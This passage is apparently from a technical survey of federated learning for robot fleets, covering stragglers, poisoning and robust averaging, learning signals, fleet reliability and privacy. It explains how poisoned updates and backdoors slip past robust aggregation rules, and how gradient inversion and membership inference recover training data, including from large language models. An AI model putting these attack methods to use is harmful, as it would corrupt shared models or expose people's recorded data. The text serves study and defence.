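In a synchronous round, the coordinator waits for a set of machines and then averages their updates. To avoid waiting for the slowest, it can invite more machines than it needs and close the round early. Google's phone system invited 1.3 times the required number, according to *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, and rejected 22% of training sessions because the results came too late. Rejecting late results wastes a lot of work and, if slow devices have unusual data, leaves that data underrepresented. Li and colleagues therefore let a slow machine send whatever it has finished, and use the FedProx penalty to keep the models from moving too far apart when machines do different amounts of work.

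In asynchronous training, the coordinator applies each update as it arrives, so no machine waits for the others. Daly and colleagues note that Meta has used this approach for phones. But updates can be *stale*, meaning that a machine computed them from an old version of the model. Suppose B downloads the model at $w=0$, takes ten steps and reports a movement of +9.7, but other updates have meanwhile brought the shared weight to 7. If the coordinator adds half of B's movement, as it would when averaging two updates, the weight jumps to 11.9, beyond the optimum of either machine.

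*Stragglers Are Not Disaster* (2021) argues for using late gradients instead of discarding them. A simple safeguard is to shrink each update more the older it is. This protects the model from jumps like the one above, but it also means that a machine that is always late has less influence on the model.

Machines that miss rounds have a similar effect, which can be larger than that of client drift. Suppose A and B take one step per round, which removes drift, but B appears in only a quarter of the rounds. When B is missing, the coordinator averages over A alone, so the weight hovers around 3 instead of 7.5 and the model favors the machine that is online more often.

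If the coordinator knows how often B appears, it can correct this by counting B's movement four times whenever it arrives, while still dividing by two. The weight then hovers around 7.5, although it swings more from round to round. The correction needs a record of which robots were absent, which a fleet operator has, but it cannot recover anything from a robot that never reports. Cold weather drains batteries, so robots working in snow may be offline more often than others. An operator who averages whatever arrives will then learn less about snow than the fleet has experienced.

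### Faults, poisoning and robust averages

A broken camera, a swapped label or a memory error can corrupt an update. Deliberately corrupting updates is called *poisoning*. In data poisoning, the attacker gives a machine misleading examples and lets it train normally. Model poisoning requires breaking into the machine, after which the attacker can send any update. Researchers call a machine that may send anything *Byzantine*, whether the cause is a fault or malice. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) notes that one such machine can shift a plain average of the updates by any amount.

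Suppose five machines send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −50 for one weight. The mean is −9.2, so the model moves a long way in the wrong direction. Several other rules give sensible answers:

| Rule | What the coordinator does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Takes the middle value | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest, then averages | 0.97 |
| Krum | Picks the update closest to its neighbours | 1.0 |
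| Norm bounding, with a limit of 2 | Shrinks −50 to −2, then averages | 0.4 |
| Centred clipping, within 0.5 of last round's result of 1.0 | Pulls −50 in to 0.5, then averages | 0.9 |

In a real model, the coordinator applies the median and the trimmed mean to each weight separately. Krum instead compares whole updates. If the coordinator expects at most $f$ bad machines among $n$, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the smallest total. Here $n=5$ and $f=1$, so each update is compared with its two nearest neighbours. The totals are 0.01 for each update of 1.0, 0.02 for 0.9 and for 1.1, and about 5,192 for −50.

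Krum would be a poor fit for the imagined fleet. With 10,000 updates of 3 billion entries each, the coordinator would have to compare about 50 million pairs, then keep one robot's update and discard the other 9,999. The Multi-Krum variant averages several of the best-scoring updates instead. Norm bounding and centred clipping need only one pass over the updates. They limit how far a bad update can move the model, but do not remove it.

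### How much protection a fleet needs

Many studies of these rules let the attacker control 20% to 50% of the machines. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that this is unrealistic, because even a quarter of the phones running Google's keyboard would be about 250 million devices. It puts the practical limit at about 0.1% of devices for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which is harder because the attacker must break into each device.

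At those levels, even plain averaging lost little accuracy in most cases. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, data poisoning lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1% and model poisoning lowered it to 82.9%. The worst case was handwriting recognition, where model poisoning by one device in 10,000 cut accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4%, a loss few operators would accept. With a robust rule, attackers who controlled 1% of the devices usually reduced accuracy by less than one point, and norm bounding protected as well as more elaborate methods.

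For a fleet of 10,000 robots, the two limits are ten robots and one robot. But those limits describe phones with separate owners. Robots in a fleet share a manufacturer and software, so an attacker who breaks into one may be able to break into all of them. Data poisoning could also be easy for a customer with 300 robots on its premises, who controls what 3% of the fleet records. A batch of faulty cameras can also corrupt hundreds of updates in the same way, without any attacker.

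Shejwalkar and colleagues also considered only attacks that lower accuracy in general. A *backdoor* changes the model's output only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a sticker on a sign, so checking average accuracy will not reveal it. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 defences against 15 attacks in 2,040 settings. In a digit-recognition task, a simple backdoor worked on 50% to 63% of triggered images, averaged over the defences, when all machines had similar data. When their data differed, it worked on about 90%, while ordinary accuracy stayed above 92%. These averages include defences never designed for backdoors, so a well-chosen defence should do better. They still show that protection measured on machines with similar data may not hold when their data differ.

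### When honest machines look like attackers

Differing data causes trouble here because most robust rules reduce the influence of updates that disagree with the rest. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 robots work in snow and that one weight matters only there. Each snow robot sends a change of +1 for that weight, and the other 9,800 send 0. The mean is 0.02, so the shared policy learns to handle snow over many rounds. The median is 0, and so is a trimmed mean that drops 2% at each end, because the top 2% are the 200 snow robots. Krum also gives 0, because it picks the update of a robot that has never seen snow.

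Now suppose there is no snow, and an attacker controls 200 robots and sends +1 from each. The coordinator receives the same 10,000 numbers, so no rule that uses only the updates can keep the first set and reject the second.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this into a theorem. Let $\delta$ be the attackers' share of the machines and $\zeta^2$ the average squared difference between an honest machine's gradient and the honest average. For any training method, there are cases in which the error, measured by the squared gradient of the honest machines' loss, stays at or above a constant times $\delta\zeta^2$ however long training runs. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) finds a similar limit for two standard methods, using two honest machines that pull in opposite directions, much like A and B.

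The harm can occur without an attacker. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi trained a digit recogniser on 20 honest machines that held different data, with some digits much rarer than others. The table shows their accuracies and those that Shejwalkar and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 split unevenly across 1,000 machines.

| Rule | Digits, some of them rare | Same, with bucketing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
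| Mean | 98.8% | 98.7% | 86.6% |
| Median of each weight | 80.4% | 95.6% | 84.2% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 84.6% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 46.9% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | not tested |
| Norm bounding | not tested | not tested | 86.6% |

The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. In the digit experiment, the models trained with Krum and both medians learned only the two or three most common digits. Their overall accuracy was still 80% or 90% because the test contained few of the rare digits. A fleet's overall results could likewise look excellent while its policy failed on every icy ramp.

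Bucketing, the remedy in the third column, shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies the robust rule to the group averages. With groups of two, averaging an unusual update with an ordinary one makes it stand out less. But *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that one bad update also corrupts its group's average, so the share of bad inputs to the rule can double. It recommends averaging each update with its nearest neighbours instead. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) reports that both kinds of mixing require extra computation and can lower the share of attackers that a rule tolerates.

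The lower bound assumes that honest machines still disagree at the best shared model. If a model is large enough to suit all of them, their gradients all shrink as training proceeds, and an attacker's update stands out. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi prove that training can then reach the optimum despite a small share of attackers. A policy with 3 billion weights may be able to drive one way on snow and another on dry ground, provided the two look different on camera. But if black ice looks like wet asphalt, the robots' experience will conflict however large the model is.

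### Who loses influence

Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, examined the problem using simple models and real medical data from groups of four to six hospitals or regions that genuinely differed. The median, the geometric median and similar rules gave the least influence to whichever site sent the most atypical updates. That site was the smallest of four heart-disease hospitals, with 30 patients to train on, but the largest of six skin-image centres, with 53.4% of the training images. The skin-image centre received less than half the influence it would have had under an equal split. In a breast-cancer dataset, Krum often chose the smallest region, and the score was 69.0, compared with 82.0 for plain averaging.

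Weighting each site by the amount of data it holds can undo the protection, even though it seems fairer. In a weighted median, a site with more than half of the weight decides every result. The large skin-image centre left the other five with almost no influence when it was honest, and accuracy dropped to around 12% when it attacked. Malkani recommends filtering by number of sites before weighting, or using centred clipping without weights, which had almost no downside in normal operation.

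Losing a site itself lowers accuracy. When the large centre attacked, the unweighted median and similar rules lost 11 to 13 points of accuracy. Malkani also trained without that centre to separate the causes, and found that 7.5 to 10.4 points came from the absence of its honest data and only 2.3 to 3.8 from the attack. A rule that excludes an honest site by mistake causes the larger of these losses for no benefit.

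Robust rules can make an attack worse. In one test on the heart data, the attacker's update stayed within the normal spread of honest ones. Using the median lowered the score of the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 points, while plain averaging left it about the same. *Fairis* (2026) describes the same weakness against attacks that make a model unfair to some group while preserving its overall accuracy. The updates in these attacks are not outliers, so rules based on distance do not catch them.

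### Using more than the updates

To distinguish updates learned in snow from malicious ones, the coordinator needs information that the attacker does not control. A fleet operator has each robot's location, the weather there, the robot's maintenance record and perhaps the recordings themselves. It could put the 200 snow robots in their own group, take the median within each group, and average the medians in proportion to group size. The snow group's median is +1 and the combined update is 0.02, the same as the plain mean, but a few faulty robots can no longer distort it. However, an attacker now needs only 101 robots to control what the policy learns about snow, compared with more than 5,000 to control the median of the whole fleet.

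The operator should form these groups from its own records. If it groups robots by the similarity of their updates, as Pal and colleagues do to help dissimilar robots learn together, attackers who send matching updates will be placed in a group of their own.

A small trusted dataset can also help. In FLTrust, one of the defences that Zhang and colleagues tested, the coordinator trains on its own clean data and gives more weight to updates that point in the same direction as its own. It ignores updates that point in the opposite direction or at right angles. The trusted data must therefore include snow, or the defence will exclude the robots that trained in it. Such checks also require the coordinator to see individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

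The layout with eight regional data centres makes some of this easier, since each centre holds its robots' recordings and can check a suspicious episode before training on it. Combining the eight results is harder. Krum needs at least $2f+3$ participants to withstand $f$ bad ones, so with eight centres it can tolerate two. But if only one centre serves a snowy region, its update will probably differ most from the others every winter, and Krum would rarely choose it. Centred clipping would keep a limited contribution from that centre in every round, but it would also let a centre that an attacker had taken over contribute up to the same limit.

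## Turning a fleet's experience into better action

Combining updates correctly helps only if each machine has something useful to learn from. A recording of a robot dropping a parcel does not show the movement that would have prevented the drop. Training therefore also needs a *signal*, which is information about what the robot should have done, or at least about whether it succeeded. Robot fleets get this signal from demonstrations, corrections, success labels and rewards. How well each source scales with the fleet depends mainly on how much human time it takes.

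### What each kind of signal costs

To demonstrate a task, a person moves the robot through it by remote control, which roboticists call *teleoperation*. The policy then learns to predict the person's movements from the camera images and joint positions at each moment. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, explains that these recordings closely match what the robot can physically do because they come from the robot itself. But each hour of recording occupies both a robot and a person. Operators often can't feel what the gripper is touching, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings end up being useful.

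Corrections make better use of robot time than additional demonstrations do. A person watches the robot work and takes over when it is about to fail, and the policy learns from what the person does next. This teaches it to recover from its own mistakes, which a skilled demonstrator rarely makes. *SOP* compared the two methods on a policy pretrained with half of the available data. Another 80 hours of demonstrations raised its success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of practice with corrections raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. The study had ten robots, so those three hours were at most 30 robot-hours. However, someone has to watch the whole time.

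A success label is a yes or no for a whole episode. A person can give one in seconds, but it does not show which of several thousand movements caused a failure. In *reinforcement learning*, or learning by trial and error, the robot receives a numerical reward, and training makes the movements that led to high rewards more likely. Robot fleets often use the success label as the reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a person still has to judge each outcome.

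If one person can watch ten robots, correcting the imagined fleet of 10,000 would take 1,000 people whenever the whole fleet was working. If attempts were as short as in phone packaging, the fleet would also produce 1.2 million episodes a day. Judging them at ten seconds each would take 3,300 hours, or about 420 eight-hour shifts. A delivery company could avoid most of this work by asking recipients to confirm that their parcels arrived, but the confirmation would not show whether the robot had forced someone off the pavement on the way.

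### Practising what usually goes wrong

The 96-robot study, *Learning from Fleet Experience*, tries to do without human corrections once a policy works reasonably well. In its method, Collective Experience Learning, the policy learns by imitating actions from the robots' own successful attempts. People only label the outcomes and reset the scene.

A policy can improve by imitating its own successful attempts, because better choices are more common in those than in its attempts overall. Suppose a robot uses grasp A half the time and grasp B the other half, and that A works 90% of the time and B 60%. The robot succeeds in 75% of attempts, and 60% of those successes used A. A policy that imitates the successes will use A 60% of the time and succeed in 78% of attempts. Another round raises the success rate to about 81%.

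The algorithm does this in four steps, but it concentrates on the parts of the task where the robots have been failing:

1. The robots attempt the task on their own, and an operator marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Recent successes go into a shared store. The policy never imitates the actions in a failed attempt.
2. Software converts each moment into a list of numbers that describes the camera images and the joint positions. Two moments have similar lists if the scenes look alike and the arms are in similar poses.
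3. For each failure, the software takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the end and searches the successes for similar stretches. The successful robot may have taken up to twice as long over the same movement. The software keeps the ten best matches, at most one per episode, and adds a second of recording on either side.
4. Training imitates short runs of actions from the store, and picks the matched ones more often.

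The last step gives each run $i$ a priority $w_i$, and training picks runs in proportion to their priorities. After each failure, the priority becomes

$$w_i \leftarrow 0.88\,w_i + o_i$$

where $o_i$ is the fraction of the run that lies inside a matched stretch. A new run starts at 0.5. If three failures in a row match all of it, its priority rises to 3.0, while a run that none of them matched falls to 0.34. Training then picks the first run about nine times as often as the second.

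On phone packaging with 16 robots, the policy improved from 79.2% to 86.7% with this selection. When the researchers turned the matching off and imitated all successes equally, it fell to 64.2%. The paper proves that a small enough step towards a policy's current successes improves it. But real training takes many steps and reuses successes from earlier versions of the policy, so the proof does not guarantee improvement there. Successes may also over-represent whatever already goes well. In the 96-robot run, some robots succeeded in most of their attempts while others failed in most of theirs, so the store probably held far more recordings from the first group.

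### Results on robots that supplied no data

The researchers trained a separate policy for each of five tasks. They tested each policy 120 times, 60 on each of two robots that had supplied no training data. Six people also tried each task 20 times by remote control.

| Task | Robots in training | Starting policy | After learning from the fleet | People using remote control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
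| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Plugging in a charger and setting down a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Packaging a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |
| Mean | | 81.0% | 97.3% | 80.7% |

The mean failure rate fell from 19.0% to 2.7%. The phone-packaging policy succeeded in 118 of 120 attempts, but with so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 94% to 99.5%. The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks because the people used remote control, which is clumsy. One operator packaged the phone successfully in 5 of 20 attempts, and two others each succeeded in 19 of 20.

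Policies trained only on demonstrations had a mean success rate of 36.3%. Human corrections raised it to 81.0% before the fleet learned from its own experience, which added fewer percentage points. In the successful episodes recorded during the correction stage, people controlled the robot in 40% to 75% of the frames, depending on the task. The study therefore shows that a fleet can improve a fairly good policy without more corrections, but not that it can learn a new task without any.

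The method also beat two established methods by an average of about 12 percentage points each, but the comparison was uneven. One of them learned on a single robot from 30 to 100 episodes per task, while the 96-robot run recorded 9,834 episodes. The other used the fleet's data but had only one round of improvement, although it was originally designed to repeat the process.

### Why small fleets got worse

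Learning from the fleet's own experience did not always help. The table gives success rates for the two tasks with the largest fleets. The policies in the "own experience" columns started at 79.2% for phone packaging and 81.7% for the stool. Those in the "corrections" columns started from demonstrations alone, at 1.7% and 63.3%, so the results of the two methods can't be compared directly.

| Robots | Phone packaging, own experience | Phone packaging, corrections | Stool, own experience | Stool, corrections |
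|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not tested | 1.7% | not tested | 1.7% |
| 4 | 50.8% | 32.5% | not tested | 80.0% |
| 8 | 70.8% | 65.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| 16 | 86.7% | 67.5% | 92.5% | 63.3% |
| 32 | 92.5% | not tested | 93.3% | not tested |
| 64 | 95.0% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| 96 | 98.3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

With eight robots, the policies for both tasks ended up worse than they started. On all five tasks, the smallest fleet the researchers tried made the policy worse. The flower and T-shirt policies had only two or three fewer successes in 120 attempts, but with two robots the phone-charging policy's success rate fell from 60% to 40%. The paper suggests that a small fleet records too few successes to match the variety of its failures.

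Every robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also collected more data. The results therefore do not show whether 96 robots working for one day would beat 16 robots working for six days. Both would produce the same number of episodes, but the 96 robots would cover more variation between machines. This matters to an operator deciding whether to buy more robots or wait longer.

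Gains from corrections levelled off sooner. Going from eight to 16 robots added 2.5 points on phone packaging but lowered the result on the stool by nearly 17. According to the paper, one possible reason is that people could not supervise the larger fleet closely enough. The collected data also changed with fleet size, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

### Keeping the fleet at work

The 96-robot run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30, with an hour for lunch. The researchers recorded 30 faults on 22 robots. Nineteen began with computers or the network, nine with hardware such as joints and batteries, and two with a robot that was not ready. Several robots sometimes failed together, so the 30 faults made up 19 separate events, one every 22 minutes on average. The run lost 8.3 robot-hours to these faults, or 1.3% of the total.

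The loss stayed small because a fault stopped only the robot it affected. The system restarted that robot's software, discarded its unfinished episode and rejected any action computed before the fault, because the action might no longer have suited the robot's position. A replay of the logs suggests that the fleet would have collected only 74% as many episodes if every fault had stopped all the robots for ten minutes.

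Larger fleets depend even more on this isolation. If each of $N$ robots causes $\lambda$ fault events an hour, and each event stops the fleet for $t$ hours, the share of time left for work is

$$\frac{1}{1+N\lambda t}$$

The run had $\lambda = 0.0288$ fault events per robot-hour. At that rate, 10,000 robots would have a fault event every 12.5 seconds, and stopping all of them for two minutes each time would leave 9% of the day for work. The formula does not cover a failure of the cloud servers or the robots' link to them, which would stop every robot at once.

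The faults reduced collection far less than waiting for every robot before each policy update would have. Waiting would have cut collection to 33%, with each round lasting 9.3 minutes, compared with 4.1 minutes for a typical robot's cycle. Shortening the pauses caused by faults to normal length would have raised that 33% only to 42%.

The robots lost more time to human work than to faults. Outside the lunch break, only 65 of the 96 robots were moving on average, and much of the remaining time was spent on resets. A delivery fleet would need fewer resets because each new delivery provides a new scene, but someone would still have to rescue a robot that had fallen off a kerb.

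### What two other fleets found

*SOP* trained one policy for three kinds of task, which the 96-robot study did not test. With ten robots and human corrections, the policy succeeded in 94% of attempts at restocking groceries, 96% at folding laundry and 98% at assembling boxes. In a smaller test with groceries alone, one robot took 173.6 minutes to reach 80% success, and four took 71.7. Four times as many robots made learning only 2.4 times faster and used about 65% more robot time in total, although the paper calls the speedup near-linear. Its figures for completed work per hour leave out the time people spent resetting scenes.

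Wang and colleagues relied more on trial and error. Their system trains a second network, the *critic*, to estimate how likely the robot is to succeed if it makes movement $a$ in situation $s$. After each recorded movement, training pushes this estimate $Q$ towards

$$r + \gamma V(s')$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next situation, $V$ is the value of being in it, and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. A success at the end of a five-minute task raises the value of the situation just before it, and repeated training carries that credit back to earlier movements. The policy then shifts towards movements with higher estimates.

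The system sets $V$ from the distribution of estimates for a situation, using a percentile instead of the average. Suppose eight recorded movements from one situation have estimates of 0.2 and two have 0.9. The average is only 0.34, but the 90th percentile is 0.9, which shows that a good option exists. The system uses a lower percentile when the estimates are uncertain, because a high estimate may then reflect luck rather than skill. On the four long tasks, such as brewing tea, this method scored 0.91, compared with 0.78 for a more conventional estimate.

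The average score across all eight tasks rose from 0.76 with demonstrations alone to 0.95. The long tasks were marked step by step, with half marks for minor imperfections or a single retry, so the average is not quite a success rate. Human corrections scored only 0.73 on the long tasks. This seems to contradict *SOP*, but the two studies used different long tasks, and corrections did well at restocking groceries in both. In *SOP*, corrections beat a reinforcement-learning method by the widest margin on groceries, probably because reliable value estimates are hard to learn for hundreds of different products. The best signal seems to depend on the task.

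Learning by trial and error still took a lot of human work. Wang and colleagues started with 336.6 hours of demonstrations and 187.9 hours in which people deliberately guided the robots into failures and awkward situations. The fleet then practised for about 60 robot-hours, with people intervening when necessary. People had therefore spent nearly nine hours guiding the robots beforehand for each hour of practice. The method has no explicit model of safety, which matters more for robots that learn among pedestrians than for robots at workstations.

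All three fleets used robots of a single type. A learned policy often fits only one kind of body, and Nguyen and colleagues explain that joints and sensors have to be matched before another kind of robot can use it. Wheeled delivery robots might therefore learn little about stairs from legged robots, even if one company owned both.

### How cars choose what to upload

Cars have an advantage over these robots because their drivers already demonstrate the task and need no extra pay for it. Rivian, an American maker of electric cars, describes a system designed to learn from human driving, especially its "unpredictable nuances". When an event matches a predefined tag, the car sends a recording of it to the company's cloud, where software sorts and labels it. In Fortune (2025), Rivian's chief executive, RJ Scaringe, explains that the company uses these events to train a large driving model away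 from the cars. It then *distils* that model by training a smaller one to imitate it, and installs the smaller model in the vehicles.

Some of the data arrives in bulk. *How Rivian transformed its Autonomy data ingestion*, an account by Rivian's supplier Amazon Web Services, describes data already being uploaded from storage devices as fast as the devices allowed.

Selecting events keeps the data volume manageable, but the selection rule determines what the model can learn. A tag for hard braking would capture a driver who saw a cyclist late but miss one who never saw the cyclist. Engineers can reduce this problem by also uploading a small random sample of ordinary driving, which shows how common the tagged events are and may include events that no tag covers. Human drivers also make mistakes, so engineers need to check the quality of the recordings before a model imitates them. Rivian's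 statements describe how the data moves but are not evidence of how much the driving improves.

### Real experience or simulation

Language models learned from existing text. Potter points out that estimates put the stock of usable text at around 300 trillion tokens, and that no comparable public stock of robot recordings exists. Companies disagree about how much real data they need to make up for this. In *Here’s A $32 Million Bet That Robots Don’t Need A Billion Dollars*, Koetsier (2026) contrasts the robot maker Figure, which has committed a billion dollars to collecting real-world data, with investors backing a much cheaper route.

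Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, argues that robots will follow the path of language models, which first learned by imitating text and then became more reliable by practising on problems that a computer scored. Robot policies are still mostly at the imitation stage, and Vedder considers it untenable for people to correct them on every new task. Vedder expects robots to practise in conventional physics simulators built from real scenes, and the resulting policies to be transferred to real robots. Broad pretraining already helps. By Vedder's account, GPT-6 Astra, which learned partly from first-person videos of people and from teleoperation recordings, can control robots in basic tasks without further training.

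Simulation has worked well for teaching robots to walk. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, reports that Figure produced years of simulated practice in a few hours, and that its real robot could then walk without adjustments. AI can now build some of these simulations. O'Shei (2026), in *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck*, discusses research in which coding agents set up the virtual scene and write the reward, with no human demonstrations. If a simulated arm fails to drop a syringe into a disposal box, the agent can change the box or the reward and try again.

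The policy learns to succeed in the simulator, even where the simulator is wrong. O'Shei points to friction, sensor noise and backlash, which is the play between worn or loosely fitting gears. Lee notes that simulation has worked less well for many other tasks than for walking. The simulation used by Duan and colleagues also left out the calibration differences between their real arms. People are probably even harder to simulate than gears, because a pedestrian reacts to the robot and may react differently after meeting it every day for a month.

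Vedder's objection to human corrections is persuasive, but it does not rule out learning from real experience, since the final stage of improvement in the 96-robot study used no corrections. In *SOP*, policies with more pretraining ended up better after practising on real robots, so broad data from elsewhere should reduce what a fleet has to learn for itself. But a few hours of practice aimed at a policy's own mistakes helped far more than an extra 80 hours of general demonstrations. None of the three robot-fleet studies compared real practice with practice in simulation, so they cannot show which is better value.

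Simulations and recordings from a real fleet can be used together. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that turns one real task into many simulated variations for training and testing. World Labs has an interest in promoting the simulations it develops, but its method also needs recordings of real scenes to start from, which a working fleet produces every day.

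How much a fleet needs simulation depends partly on its size. A laboratory with ten robots gains a lot of practice from a simulator. The imagined fleet already works 80,000 robot-hours a day, about nine years of continuous operation for one robot, so it needs simulation less for routine deliveries. It would still need it for events that are too rare or too dangerous to practise. Engineers can simulate a child running in front of the robot a thousand times and use the fleet's recordings to check whether real children move as the simulated ones do.

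## Protecting the people the machines record

A robot that trains on its own recordings and sends only an update can still reveal what it recorded. The robot computes the update from the recordings, so whoever receives it can sometimes reconstruct them.

### How an update reveals its data

The simplest case is a neuron in a network's first layer. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and passes on the total if it is positive. If only one image $x$ activates the neuron, the gradient for its weights is $c\,x$ and the gradient for its bias is $c$, the rate at which the error changes with the neuron's total. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the image. For three pixels of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5 with $c=-0.3$, the weight gradients are −0.06, −0.21 and −0.15, and dividing them by −0.3 gives the exact pixel values.

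Researchers call this *gradient inversion*. Larger batches make it harder, because the division returns a blend of all the images that activated the neuron. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) gets around this by finding a neuron that only one image activated, recovering that image and subtracting its share from the whole gradient. This may leave another neuron with only one image, in which case the process repeats. A coordinator that only watched recovered 99.7% of the photographs in batches of 64 and 94.7% in batches of 128, but 17.5% in batches of 256. A coordinator that chose the network's starting values to suit the attack recovered 98% from batches of 300.

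These results come from a two-layer network and a single training step, so they don't carry over directly to a large policy that trains all night. But the least typical images came out first, which is still worrying because in a fleet's recordings these could include images of the only wheelchair user on a site.

For deeper networks, the usual attack starts from a guessed image, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the guess until that gradient matches the real one. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, found that this mostly fails on modern image models. They attacked five models trained on photographs 224 pixels on a side, the size used in the 96-robot run. Only one model gave a partly recognisable picture when the batch held a single photograph, and with two photographs the result was noise.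 However, they tested one target image per setting and excluded attackers who already have a good model of what the pictures look like. They also warn that the small networks common in medical imaging resemble the ones that leaked.

Large language models appear to leak more. In a transformer, the standard design for these models, each layer receives one list of numbers per token, and its weight gradient is built entirely from combinations of those lists. If a batch has 200 tokens and each list has 2,000 entries, the gradient spans at most 200 of 2,000 directions. An attacker can therefore test whether a token was in the batch by checking whether its list fits within those directions, since an absent token's list almost certainly won't. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, used this to recover training text from models including one with 4 billion weights, slightly more than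 the imagined policy has. They still recovered most of the words after adding a little noise to the gradients. *SOMP* (2026) reports that it improves on earlier attacks most when texts are long and batches are larger.

The same geometry helps with *membership inference*, which means determining whether a given example was in the training data. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly 100% accuracy in most tests, on models of up to 14 billion weights, using one round of individual updates. The attacker needs the exact example. An outsider is unlikely to have the exact frame a robot's camera recorded, but could guess a written instruction, such as one to make a delivery to a named patient's room.

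None of these studies attacked a robot policy. An operator can't assume that size protects the policy's text, or that every image is safe because most attacks on modern image models failed.

### Hiding each update in a sum

All the attacks above need an individual update, which the coordinator doesn't need for plain averaging. *Secure aggregation* gives it only the total. Suppose robots A, B and C hold the values 4, 7 and 1 for some weight. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one robot adds and the other subtracts:

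| Robot | Value | Shared with A | Shared with B | Shared with C | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | | +50 | +20 | 74 |
| B | 7 | −50 | | +35 | −8 |
| C | 1 | −20 | −35 | | −54 |

The three messages add up to 12, the true total, because the secret numbers cancel out. Real systems draw these numbers from such a wide range that a single message reveals nothing. If a robot drops out, its secret numbers no longer cancel, so the robots exchange encrypted pieces beforehand that let the remaining robots reconstruct what is missing.

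In their 2024 review, Daly and colleagues describe a version that handles thousands of devices per round but only millions of weights, far fewer than the imagined policy has. The total can also expose a single participant's update. If 9,999 of 10,000 robots send nothing unusual, anything unusual in the total came from the remaining robot. A dishonest coordinator can also fill a round with fake participants and subtract their known updates from the total, leaving the one real update.

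The fleet's operator writes the robots' software and could have the robots send their recordings along with the updates. Phones have the same problem to a lesser degree. Secure aggregation would protect the recordings from an outside company that combined the updates, but it would protect them from the operator only if someone else could check what software the robots run.

### Limiting what any one contributor can change

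*Differential privacy* limits what anyone can learn from the result, however they obtain it. Take two sets of training data, $D$ and $D'$, that differ only in what one contributor supplied. A randomised training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of outcomes $E$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in E]+\delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that training would have been almost equally likely to produce the same model without that person's data. $\delta$ allows for a tiny probability that the limit fails.

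Training achieves this in two steps. The first is *clipping*, the norm bounding that coordinators also use against attackers, which limits each contribution to a length $C$. The second adds random noise from a bell curve. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, write the result for $B$ contributions $g_i$ as

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\mathrm{clip}(g_i,C)+\frac{C\sigma}{B}\,z$$

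where $z$ is a list of independent random numbers with standard deviation 1, and $\sigma$, the *noise multiplier*, sets how much noise there is compared with the largest possible contribution.

Every round in which someone takes part reveals a little more about them, so engineers keep a running total called the *privacy budget*. They often measure it as $\rho$, which simply adds up from round to round. With fresh noise each time, one participation costs $1/(2\sigma^2)$. A standard formula converts the total to an $\varepsilon$:

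$$\varepsilon=\rho+2\sqrt{\rho\ln(1/\delta)}$$

If all 10,000 robots in the imagined fleet contribute once a night for a year, with $\sigma=5$, each night adds 0.02 to the privacy loss. The year's total is 7.3, which gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 33 at $\delta=10^{-10}$. In Daly and colleagues' 2024 review, more than thirty of Google's keyboard models have an $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69. Google's values are lower mainly because it has millions of phones and needs each of them only a few times.

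The total noise also grows with the size of the model. With these settings, the noise in each entry of the average is only 0.0005 times the clipping limit, but over 3 billion entries it forms a vector about 27 times as long as the longest possible average update. Training may still work, because much of this noise cancels over many rounds or points in directions that hardly affect the policy. An adapter with 30 million weights would cut the ratio to about 2.7, which is another reason to prefer one.

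### Google's keyboard system of September 2026

Google has since stopped computing updates on some of its phones. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe a system in which phones upload their training data in encrypted form, and only published programs can read it. It relies on *trusted execution environments*, areas of a processor that keep their memory encrypted even from the computer's operator. The chip can also sign a statement of which program it has loaded, a process called *attestation*. The system works as follows:

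1. The phone requests an encryption key from a key service that itself runs in trusted hardware. It checks that the key service's software and the access policy, which lists the programs allowed to read the data, both appear in a public log.
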